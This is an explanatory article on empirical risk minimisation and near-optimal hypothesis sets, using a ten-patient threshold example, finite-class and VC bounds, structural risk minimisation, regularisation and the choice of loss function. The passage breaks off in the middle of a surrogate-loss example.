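# Choosing one empirical-risk minimiser or keeping a set of near-optimal hypotheses

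## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what would it mean to keep several hypotheses?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a basic machine learning method for turning examples into a prediction rule. The learner starts with a fixed collection of candidate rules and picks one with the lowest average error on the examples. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) treats least-squares regression and maximum likelihood estimation as cases of ERM. A different method keeps every rule whose average error is close to the lowest and leaves open how to use them.

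### The setting

Both methods belong to supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with its correct answer. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever passes through a strait. Someone labels several days' pictures as seabass or not seabass, and an algorithm has to use these labelled pictures to produce a rule for sorting all later ones.

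The theory's one large assumption is that every training example and every future case comes independently from the same unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) of input and answer. Vapnik splits D into a generator of inputs and a "supervisor" that returns an answer to each input. The answer may be partly random, since two pictures of the same size and brightness may show different fish. If the distribution changes between training and use, for example because of a new camera, guarantees that rest on D no longer apply.

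A hypothesis h is one candidate rule, and the hypothesis class H is the set of candidates from which the learner may choose. Somebody has to fix H before seeing the data. A loss function ℓ scores how bad a prediction is once the true answer is known. The zero-one loss, for instance, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, while the squared loss for numerical predictions is the square of the miss. Two averages of the loss then matter. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new pair from the source:

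R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

The empirical risk is its average loss on the n training examples:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

We want a hypothesis with low risk, but we cannot compute the risk without knowing D. ERM minimises the empirical risk instead. An empirical-risk minimiser is any hypothesis ĥ in H with R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h) for every h in H.

### Ten points and a threshold

Suppose a medical test gives a reading x between 0 and 1, and the label y is 1 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0 if not. The hypothesis class is the set of threshold rules h_t, for t from 0 to 1, where h_t predicts 1 when x is at least t and 0 otherwise. The sample contains ten patients.

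| Reading x | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the patient at 0.35 is ill and the one at 0.45 is healthy.

To compare empirical risk with risk, the example needs a source, which a real learner would not have. Suppose readings are uniformly distributed over the interval, illness begins at 0.4, and each label has a one-in-ten chance of being flipped. The rule h_t then errs with probability 0.1 wherever it agrees with the threshold at 0.4, and with probability 0.9 between t and 0.4. Its risk under the zero-one loss is therefore 0.1 + 0.8 · |t − 0.4|. The sample above contains two flipped labels, at 0.35 and 0.45, which is slightly unlucky, since about a quarter of samples of this size contain two or more.

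| Threshold t | Readings with a wrong prediction | Empirical risk | Risk | Risk above the best in the class | Risk minus empirical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.35, 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
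| 0.7 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The last two columns show excess risk and the generalisation gap, which are easy to confuse. Excess risk is the risk of the learner's output minus the lowest risk in the class. The generalisation gap of a hypothesis is its risk minus its own empirical risk, so it measures how far the training score understates the risk. For the threshold at 0.3 both equal 0.08, but only because the lowest empirical risk and the lowest risk in this class are both 0.1. The threshold at 0.4 is the best rule in the class, so its excess risk is zero, but its gap is negative. Its error rate on these ten patients is higher than its risk, and ERM does not choose it. The rules that ERM does choose look better on the sample than they are. This is the usual direction of the error, because ERM chooses rules for their low empirical risk.

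Terminology varies between texts. Sutherland's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2025) uses "estimation error" for the extra loss from a poor choice within the class, and "excess error" for the extra loss relative to the best predictor of any form. The difference between them is the approximation error, which is the extra loss from using a class that lacks the ideal rule. In the threshold example it is zero, because the flips are random and no rule of any kind can do better than the threshold at 0.4.

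The uniform deviation Δ is the largest absolute difference between risk and empirical risk over all hypotheses in H. In the example, Δ is 0.12, at t = 0.55, where the empirical risk is 0.1 and the risk is 0.22. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of a class of yes/no rules is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the left-hand point of a pair and 0 to the right-hand one, so d = 1. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, d = 3.

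### Whether a perfect rule exists, and what the learner may output

A problem is realisable when some hypothesis in the class makes no errors on the source. If the test had no flipped labels, the threshold at 0.4 would be such a hypothesis, and the lowest empirical risk on any sample would be zero. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner then aims for a small excess risk, since a small risk may be impossible. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) uses "agnostic" more narrowly, only for problems where the lowest risk in the class is strictly above zero. The ten-patient problem is agnostic in both senses, with a lowest risk of 0.1. A perfect fit to a finite sample does not prove that a problem is realisable, since a class in which every hypothesis makes some errors on the source can still fit ten points.

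A proper learner always outputs a member of H, while an improper learner may output something else. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) also calls improper learning "representation-independent". ERM is proper by definition, but a majority vote over members of H usually is not. For example, a vote among three classifiers with straight-line boundaries in the plane can produce a boundary with corners, which no single line matches. Threshold rules are an exception, because a vote among an odd number of them equals the threshold rule at their median. But a rule that predicts 0 for low readings, 1 for high ones and makes no prediction in the middle is not itself a threshold rule.

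### Why "the" minimiser is a misleading phrase

The table shows two thresholds with the lowest empirical risk, but infinitely many others tie with them. Every t above 0.25 and up to 0.35 misclassifies only the patient at 0.45, and every t above 0.45 and up to 0.55 misclassifies only the patient at 0.35. The thresholds 0.3 and 0.5 give opposite answers for a fifth of all patients, and the risk ranges from 0.14 to 0.22 across the two intervals.

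Sterkenburg remarks in a footnote that ERM is "not quite an algorithm", because its definition doesn't specify how to break ties. A program has to break them somehow. One that tries the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on from the left, and keeps the first with the fewest errors, returns 0.3. It returns 0.5 if it starts from the right. Sterkenburg sets the issue aside because the standard analysis holds for every way of breaking ties. This is correct, but a bound that covers all the minimisers at once doesn't help to choose among them.

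Some ties are harmless. In an example of Sutherland's, a linear regression receives each person's height twice, once in metres and once in inches. Weight can move from one input to the other without changing any prediction, so infinitely many weight vectors reach the minimum and describe the same function on such data. Their predictions would differ only if the source changed and the two columns stopped matching. By contrast, the thresholds 0.3 and 0.5 are different functions even on the source that produced the sample. Ties are also common in classes that practitioners use. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) observe in *REALITrees* that the minimiser is rarely unique for decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes/no questions.

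A minimiser may also fail to exist. With the zero-one loss, a non-empty class always has one, because the empirical risk on n examples can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The logistic loss scores a numerical prediction ŷ against a label y of +1 or −1 as log(1 + exp(−ŷy)), which approaches zero as ŷ grows in the direction of y but never reaches it. If some linear rule puts every training example strictly on its correct side, repeatedly doubling all its weights lowers the empirical risk towards zero, which no linear rule attains. Sutherland notes that nearly everything in the theory carries over to approximate minimisers, so this is mostly a problem of wording.

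### Keeping everything close to the minimum

The near-optimal set collects all the approximate minimisers. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, it contains every hypothesis whose empirical risk lies within ε of the minimum:

Ĥ(ε) = {h in H : R̂(h) ≤ min R̂ + ε}

Where no minimum exists, the greatest lower bound takes its place, and for any ε above zero the set then still has members.

For the ten patients, the minimum empirical risk is 0.1. With ε = 0, the set contains only the exact minimisers, which are the thresholds in (0.25, 0.35] and (0.45, 0.55]. Empirical risk moves in steps of 0.1, so any tolerance below 0.1 gives the same set. With ε = 0.1, the set contains every rule with at most two errors, which means all thresholds in (0.15, 0.65]. Raising ε can only add members. Here it adds the thresholds between the two intervals, including 0.4, which is the best rule in the class but not an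 exact minimiser. How large ε must be to guarantee that the set includes the best rule depends on Δ.

The idea of keeping several hypotheses has two separate origins. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented a method that finds all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples and removes any that a new example contradicts. Mitchell discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit the sample without error. If the patient at 0.35 had been labelled healthy and the patient at 0.45 ill, as illness from 0.4 upwards implies, the version space would be the thresholds in (0.35, 0.45]. With the actual labels, no threshold fits every patient and the version space is empty, which is the weakness of the concept when labels are noisy.

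The second origin is in statistics. In the essay *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models have about the same lowest error. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses tell incompatible stories of one event. Breiman's simplest example is a regression that may use five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and generally many of them come within 1% of the best fit while implying that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

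Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, studied the set behind this effect, which they called the "Rashomon set". They measured closeness to a reference model that the analyst chooses in advance, such as a flowchart already in use in an emergency room. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used the empirical-risk minimiser as the reference model, which gives exactly the near-optimal set defined above. Mitchell's version space is the special case in which the minimum empirical risk and ε are both zero.

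Current definitions differ in ways that change the set. Nguyen and colleagues, who write of an "ε-version space", use a multiplicative tolerance and keep every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best, where the score is the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. If the score were empirical risk alone, increasing ε would not enlarge the set in the realisable case, because the lowest risk would be zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The term "empirical Rashomon set" also varies in meaning. Fisher and colleagues use it for a set defined by loss on the sample instead of expected loss. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), it means the near-optimal models among those actually trained, since computing the full set for a neural network is generally intractable. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) lists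 other names, including "sets of good models" and "sets of competing models".

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1 to 3% drop in accuracy as a typical value of ε. With ten patients, a tolerance that small would admit only the exact minimisers.

### Four uses of a set

A set of hypotheses does not by itself give a prediction. For example, the set for ε = 0.1 contains thresholds from just above 0.15 up to 0.65, and a new patient might have a reading of 0.5.

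The learner can draw one member at random and use it. If all thresholds in the set are equally likely, the prediction is 1 with probability 0.7, because seven tenths of them lie at or below 0.5.

Someone who keeps several hypotheses can choose one by a criterion other than fit to the sample. A clinic that wants as few false alarms as possible would take the highest threshold, 0.65, and predict 0. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches of the set for less discriminatory models in research on predicting reoffending.

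It can let the members vote, with equal weights or with more weight for those that fit better. Equal weights give a vote of 70% to 30% for 1 here. Breiman proposed this general kind of aggregation as a possible remedy for the multiplicity of good models.

Or it can answer only where all members agree. They all predict 0 for readings up to 0.15 and 1 for readings of 0.65 or more. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two members differ. Here it contains every reading strictly between 0.15 and 0.65, so the patient at 0.5 gets no prediction.

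## Why does the best hypothesis on the sample look better than it is?

In the ten-patient example, the rules that ERM chose looked better on the sample than they were, for a general reason. The empirical risk of a hypothesis is a noisy estimate of its risk, too high on some samples and too low on others. ERM picks the hypothesis with the lowest estimate out of many, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too low.

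### A thousand coin-flippers

Suppose 1,000 classifiers each answer every yes/no question by tossing their own fair coin, so each has a risk of 0.50. On 100 labelled examples, each classifier makes 50 mistakes on average, so its empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of its risk. The standard deviation is 5 mistakes. But the lowest empirical risk among the thousand is about 0.34 on average. The probability that a given classifier makes 34 or fewer mistakes is only 0.0009, but the probability that at least one of the thousand does is about 0.59.

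| Number of coin-flipping classifiers | Average lowest error on 100 examples | Risk of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

If the winner answers another 100 questions, its expected error is 0.50 again. Abu-Mostafa makes the same point with fewer tosses in a Caltech lecture. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a 0.1% chance of coming up all heads, but if 1,000 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one comes up all heads is about 63%.

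The bias does not depend on coins or on independence. Whatever the sample, the lowest empirical risk is no higher than the empirical risk of any particular hypothesis h. Its expected value is therefore no higher than R(h), and this holds for the best hypothesis in the class too. The minimiser ĥ, for its part, cannot have a lower risk than the best hypothesis. Together these give

E[R̂(ĥ)] ≤ min R(h) ≤ E[R(ĥ)]

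so the generalisation gap of the minimiser is never negative on average.

A hypothesis with a misleading score can still be as good a choice as any other. The winning coin-flipper's risk is about 0.16 higher than its sample error, but its excess risk is zero because all its rivals are just as bad. Selection does harm when a lucky bad rule beats a good one. If one classifier with a risk of 0.40 is added to the thousand coin-flippers, it makes about 40 mistakes on 100 examples, while the luckiest coin-flipper makes about 34. The good classifier therefore wins outright only about one time in ten.

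### The memorising rule

Some classes are so rich that they contain a perfect fit to any sample. The memorising rule stores the training examples, returns the stored label for any input that matches one, and gives a single fixed answer to everything else. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) applies this rule to papayas that a buyer judges by colour and softness, half of which are tasty. The rule makes no errors on the papayas already tasted and calls all others not tasty. Because colour and softness vary continuously, a new papaya almost never matches an old one exactly, so the rule calls almost every new papaya not tasty and has a risk of 1/2.

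The best hypothesis on the sample can do worse than a coin flip on new data. Franc (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization*, considers a source where the label is +1 with probability 0.8 whatever the input. The best possible rule always answers +1 and has a risk of 0.2. A memoriser that repeats the sample labels and answers −1 to unfamiliar inputs has a risk of 0.8. Franc's hypothesis class contains both rules. If the sample contains even one −1, ERM rejects the best rule because the memoriser's empirical risk is zero. The excess risk is 0.6, and more data does not reduce it.

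More data helps memorisation if inputs repeat. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that on a countable set of inputs, memorising with a majority vote over repeated examples approaches the lowest possible risk as the sample grows. This happens because the sample eventually includes nearly every input that comes up, while predictions on unseen inputs don't improve.

Ordinary function classes contain this memorising rule, even though it looks artificial. For example, the negative of the product of the squared distances from x to each positive training example is a polynomial that is zero at those examples and negative everywhere else. The classifier that answers 1 wherever this polynomial is at least zero is exactly the memorising rule. Polynomials can also overfit when the predictions are numerical. Sutherland fits polynomials of increasing degree to a small noisy sample from a cubic curve. The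 mean squared error on the training data falls from 0.23 at degree 3 to 0.07 at degree 9 and 0.00 at degree 14, while the error on test data rises from 0.34 to 3.08 and then to about 778,000.

### A bound for a finite class

A three-step derivation bounds the size of this effect for a class of N hypotheses fixed before anyone sees the data, assuming the loss lies between 0 and 1.

Start with a single hypothesis h. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent losses, each with expected value R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays from its expected value. For any distance s above zero,

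P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > s) ≤ 2·exp(−2ns²)

This does not apply directly to the minimiser ĥ, because the same examples determined which hypothesis ĥ is.

The second step covers all the hypotheses together. The uniform deviation Δ exceeds s exactly when at least one hypothesis strays by more than s. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With N hypotheses the sum is

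P(Δ > s) ≤ 2N·exp(−2ns²)

Finally, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure that we are willing to accept, and solve for s. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

For N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(ln(40,000)/20,000) ≈ √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023. For a single hypothesis it is 0.014, and for a million it is 0.030. The bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, while halving the bound takes four times as many examples. With 100 examples and 1,000 hypotheses the bound is 0.23, which is above the average deviation of 0.16 among the coin-flippers.

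Learning theorists call this behaviour uniform convergence: for any accuracy and confidence, some sample size makes Δ that small, whatever the source. Its main consequence for ERM takes one line. Let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest risk in the class. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + Δ ≤ R̂(h*) + Δ ≤ R(h*) + 2Δ

The outer steps replace a risk by an empirical risk or the reverse, and each adds at most Δ. The middle step holds because no hypothesis has a lower empirical risk than ĥ. The excess risk of any minimiser is therefore at most 2Δ, or about 0.046 in the numerical example. Sutherland calls the two differences between risk and empirical risk the overfitting of ĥ and the "underfitting" of h*. Only the first needs a bound over the whole class, because h* does not depend on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly.

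In the example of the good classifier among the coin-flippers, the minimiser's excess risk with 10,000 examples is at most 0.046 with 95% probability. Every coin-flipper has an excess risk of 0.10, so when this bound holds, ERM has chosen the good classifier. With 100 examples, 2Δ can be as large as 0.46, so the bound doesn't rule out any of the coin-flippers.

### Why the number of hypotheses belongs in the bound

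The N in this formula was once controversial. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, describe how Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in the 1960s with learners that make no training errors. A rule with risk above κ gets all n labels right with probability at most (1 − κ)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one such rule among N does so is at most N(1 − κ)ⁿ. Several distinguished colleagues thought the factor N was unnecessary. They argued that a statement that is true of every rule must be true of the rule the algorithm picks.

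In 1965, Chervonenkis answered Yakov Khurgin with an analogy. The chance that a random person in Moscow has syphilis may be 1 in 100,000, but it is much greater among the people at a venereal clinic, even though the clinic is in Moscow too. Searching for the best rule is like going to the clinic. Khurgin had assumed that each rule separately is unlikely to mislead, but the conclusion required a stronger premise, that the class is unlikely to contain any misleading rule. Khurgin objected that this amounted to demanding uniform convergence, and Chervonenkis agreed.

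The early result is still useful because it gives a much stronger bound than the general one when a perfect rule exists. In this realisable case, every minimiser has a risk of at most ln(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.001, compared with 0.046 in the agnostic setting. It is smaller because a bad rule can be chosen only if it makes no mistakes on the sample, which is much less likely than beating a good but imperfect rule by luck.

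A finite class can still be too large for the bound to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that the class of all predictors that can be written as a C++ program of at most a billion bits is finite. But the natural logarithm of its size is about 700 million, so the bound requires roughly 35 billion examples to bring Δ down to 0.1.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

The union bound is infinite when there are infinitely many hypotheses. But if a computer stores each threshold in, say, 64 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴ threshold rules, and the finite-class bound gives a Δ of at most 0.049 for 10,000 examples. This is a good estimate, but it depends on the computer's number format, which has nothing to do with how hard the problem is.

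The union bound is loose because it adds up probabilities as if no two hypotheses could go wrong on the same sample. Thresholds at 0.500 and 0.501 go wrong on almost exactly the same samples. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) replaces the number of hypotheses with the growth function m(n), which counts the different ways the class can label a set of n points. Infinitely many thresholds produce only n + 1 labellings of n points, one for each gap where the threshold can fall.

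The labelling of the sample does not settle the risk, because two rules that agree on the sample may differ elsewhere. The proof handles this by imagining a second independent sample of size n. If some hypothesis has an empirical risk far from its risk, then its error rates on the two samples probably differ as well. Only the 2n inputs now matter, and on them the class has at most m(2n) different behaviours. For each behaviour, a random reassignment of the examples to the two samples rarely produces a large difference. A union bound over the behaviours then gives, for n of at least 2/s²,

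P(Δ > s) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−ns²/8)

Whether this is useful depends on how fast m grows. If the class can label n points in every possible way, m(n) is 2ⁿ, and the exponential growth cancels the exponential decay. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that once some sample size is too large for the class to produce every labelling, m grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If the class has VC dimension d, m(n) is at most the number of ways to choose d or fewer points from n. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3, so they can produce at most 166,751 of the about 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points.

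The constants in the 1971 theorem are loose. For thresholds and 10,000 examples, it gives a bound of 0.107, which is worse than the estimate from 64-bit numbers. Later proofs removed the logarithm of n that comes from counting labellings, giving a bound on Δ of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

In many classes, but not all, the VC dimension d equals the number of adjustable parameters. Intervals on a line have two endpoints and d = 2, and upright rectangles in the plane have four sides and d = 4. However, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rules built from sin(θx) that has only one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension. Whatever the labels on a suitably placed set of points, some large θ makes the curve oscillate fast enough to fit them.

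If a class has infinite VC dimension, no sample size guarantees a learner low risk for every source, whether or not the learner uses ERM. For any sample size n, hypotheses in the class can label some set of 2n points in every possible way. If the source draws its inputs uniformly from that set, the sample contains at most half of the points, and the class still allows every labelling of the rest. For any learner, some choice of true labels therefore gives its output a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect rule.

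For yes/no classification with the zero-one loss, these results combine into what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. A class has a finite VC dimension if and only if it has uniform convergence, if and only if every way of choosing an empirical-risk minimiser succeeds, and if and only if any learner succeeds at all. Success means that a sample size exists which brings the excess risk below α with probability 1 − δ for every source. In the agnostic setting this sample size is, up to constant factors,

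(d + ln(1/δ)) / α²

for ERM and for the best possible learner alike. In the realisable case α replaces α², and a single minimiser may fall short of the best rate by a logarithmic factor.

These rates compare worst cases, though. On a particular source, another learner may do better than every minimiser.

### Limiting or penalising the options

Considering fewer hypotheses lowers each of the bounds, but it can increase approximation error because a small class may contain no good rule. In Sutherland's polynomial example, straight lines are easy to fit but have a test error of 1.22, against 0.34 for cubics. Someone who knew that the curve was cubic would restrict the class to cubics, but the form of the curve is usually unknown.

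Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis presented in their 1974 book, makes the size of the class part of the choice. The learner arranges the hypotheses into classes H₁, H₂ and so on, usually from simple to complex, and gives each class k a share pₖ of the permitted failure probability, with shares that add up to at most 1. For finite classes of sizes N₁, N₂ and so on, it then picks the hypothesis that minimises

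R̂(h) + √( ln(2Nₖ/(pₖδ)) / (2n) )

where k is the first class that contains h. The second term is the finite-class bound with pₖδ in place of δ. Because the shares sum to at most 1, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner is choosing the hypothesis with the lowest guaranteed risk.

Suppose there are ten simple rules and a million complex ones, the sample has 1,000 examples, and the failure probability δ = 0.05 is split equally between the two groups. The penalty is then 0.058 for a simple rule and 0.095 for a complex one, so a complex rule is chosen only if it makes at least 38 fewer mistakes on the sample than the best simple rule.

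Structural risk minimisation can also be used on unions of classes that are too large for ERM. Polynomial classifiers of degree k on a line have VC dimension k + 1, so the class of polynomials of all degrees has infinite VC dimension. Structural risk minimisation can still do almost as well as any given polynomial, but the number of examples it needs depends on the polynomial. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the number of extra examples needed when the degree isn't known in advance grows only with the logarithm of the degree.

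A learner can also treat each hypothesis as a class of its own, and give a rule whose description takes b bits a 2⁻ᵇ share of the failure probability δ. The penalty becomes √((b + ln(2/δ))/(2n)). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.07 for a rule of 100 bits and 0.22 for one of 1,000 bits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn against reading this as a preference for simplicity for its own sake. Another language could describe the second rule in three bits and the first in 100,000. Short descriptions carry a better guarantee only because the language was fixed before anyone saw the data, and few rules can have short descriptions in any one language. Choosing the language after seeing the data would bring back the selection effect.

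Having to fix preferences in advance is also the method's main weakness. In *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, Pour and Ben-David (2025) construct a sequence of classes on which the standard version can fail. For every sample size, there is a source on which it almost certainly returns a rule with a risk of 1/2, no better than random guessing. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee because the source may change with the sample size, and the good rule can always lie too far down the list. Their alternative trains on subsets of the data, tests the results on the examples left out, and applies the same penalty to every class, based on how many classes the sample can tell apart. On the same sources, its risk tends to zero as the sample grows. The uniform penalty helps only if the number of distinguishable classes grows slowly, and the learner is improper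 because it predicts by majority vote.

In practice people more often use regularisation, which adds a penalty directly to the empirical risk. For linear rules, a common penalty is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty's strength. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David interpret regularisation as related to structural risk minimisation, with rules of larger total weight in larger classes. The penalty also breaks ties. In Sutherland's regression with height in both metres and inches, only one weight vector minimises the empirical risk plus the penalty.

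Early stopping, another form of regularisation, ends the search for a better fit before it reaches the minimum. The forum post *Structural Risk Minimization* connects both remedies to the "optimizer's curse", in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint. The post suggests limiting the search in the same way when an AI system learns how to act from a few labelled moral decisions, but concedes that the bound assumes later decisions come from the same distribution as the examples.

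A regularised minimiser generally does not have the lowest empirical risk. With a squared-weight penalty of strength λ, its empirical risk exceeds the minimum by at most λ times the sum of the squared weights of any exact minimiser, so it is a near-minimiser when λ is small.

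## How much depends on the choice of loss function?

ERM and the bounds on its excess risk both assume a fixed loss function. But the loss determines what the learner predicts, and two reasonable losses can lead to very different answers even with unlimited data.

### Three best predictions for one dataset

Suppose a workshop's last nine repairs took 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 27 days, and the workshop wants to quote every customer the same waiting time. The hypotheses are constant predictions c. For a repair that takes y days, the squared loss is (y − c)² and the absolute loss is |y − c|. A quantile loss weights overestimates and underestimates differently. At level 0.8, each day that a repair runs over the prediction adds 0.8 to the loss, and each day that it finishes early adds 0.2.

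| Prediction | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average quantile loss (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (median) | 69.7 | **4.33** | 3.07 |
| 6 days (mean) | **60.7** | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 9 days (0.8-quantile) | 69.7 | 7.00 | **2.60** |

The bold figures are the lowest that any constant c can reach. For squared loss, the derivative of the total is −2 times the sum of the differences y − c, which is zero only when c is the mean. For absolute loss, raising c slightly increases its distance from every value below it and reduces its distance from every value above it by the same amount, so the minimum is where equal numbers of values lie on each side. The quantile loss weights each day of error by 0.2 for repairs shorter than c and by 0.8 for longer ones. Just below 9 days, seven repairs are shorter and two are longer, so raising c adds 1.4 to the total per day and subtracts 1.6.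 Just above 9 days, raising c adds 1.6 and subtracts 0.8, so the minimum is at 9.

Each number suits a different purpose. The mean is useful for planning the total workload. A quote of 9 days would have been long enough for eight of the nine customers. If the longest repair had taken 270 days, the mean would be 33, but the other two numbers would not change.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that an uninformed forecaster can outscore an informed one when the loss doesn't match the quantity being forecast. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always predicted the true mean. Another predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). If the informed forecaster had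 known that absolute error would be used, they could have predicted the median and scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that people who request forecasts should either announce the loss beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a quantile. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies the same principle to forecasts of when an event will happen. In its synthetic experiment, absolute error ranked the forecasters as expected once they reported medians.

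The loss function also changes the best prediction for yes/no outcomes. If y is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, the best constant prediction is 0.3 under squared loss and 0 under absolute loss. Minimising squared loss therefore estimates the probability that y is 1, while minimising absolute loss identifies only the more likely outcome.

### Deriving a loss from a noise assumption

One way to choose a loss is to state how the answers vary around the prediction and then pick the hypothesis that makes the observed answers most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. Suppose y equals h(x) plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and a fixed variance σ². The probability density of one answer is

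(1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y − h(x))² / (2σ²))

Independence lets us multiply the densities of the n answers. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

(n/2)·ln(2πσ²) + (1/(2σ²)) · Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))²

The first term does not depend on h, and σ² only rescales the second. The most likely hypothesis is therefore the one with the lowest average squared loss. If the noise has a density proportional to exp(−|y − h(x)|/b), the same steps lead to the absolute loss.

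For yes/no answers, let h(x) be the predicted probability that y = 1. The probability of the observed answer is h(x) if y = 1 and 1 − h(x) if y = 0, and its negative logarithm is the log loss:

−y·ln h(x) − (1 − y)·ln(1 − h(x))

The log loss is 0.11 for a prediction that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 for one that gave it 0.01. If the model turns a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)), the log loss becomes the logistic loss from the first section.

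Even the error count can be derived from a likelihood. If noise flips every label with the same probability q below 1/2, the likelihood of the labels under a rule that makes k errors on the sample is qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which falls as k rises. The ten-patient example has this kind of noise, with q = 0.1.

These assumptions justify the losses, but a loss can be used without them. The mean minimises squared loss for the repair times even though they are far from Gaussian. When noise is Gaussian, its mean and median coincide, so squared and absolute loss have the same target. The choice between them matters most for skewed data like the repair times.

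### Substitutes for the error count

A linear classifier computes a score s and predicts its sign. A tiny change to its weights usually changes no prediction, so the error count doesn't show a training algorithm which way to adjust them. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, note that agnostic learning of linear classifiers is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

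Training therefore usually minimises a surrogate loss, a function φ of the margin m = y·s that is easier to minimise. Here y is +1 or −1, so the margin is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m).

To see when this works, consider a single input whose label is +1 with probability η. A score s has the expected loss ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s), and the slope of this expression at s = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and η is above 1/2, the expected loss falls as the score becomes positive, so minimising it gives the more likely label. A convex surrogate is classification-calibrated exactly when its slope at zero exists and is negative. Bringing its risk down to the lowest level that any function can reach then brings the error rate down to its lowest level too. (Forecasters also call probabilities "calibrated" when they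 match observed frequencies, which is a different property.)

This guarantee concerns the best function of any form, and a restricted class may not contain it. The following source is an instance of a construction by Ben-David and colleagues:

| Input x | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5% |
| −0.05 | −1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |

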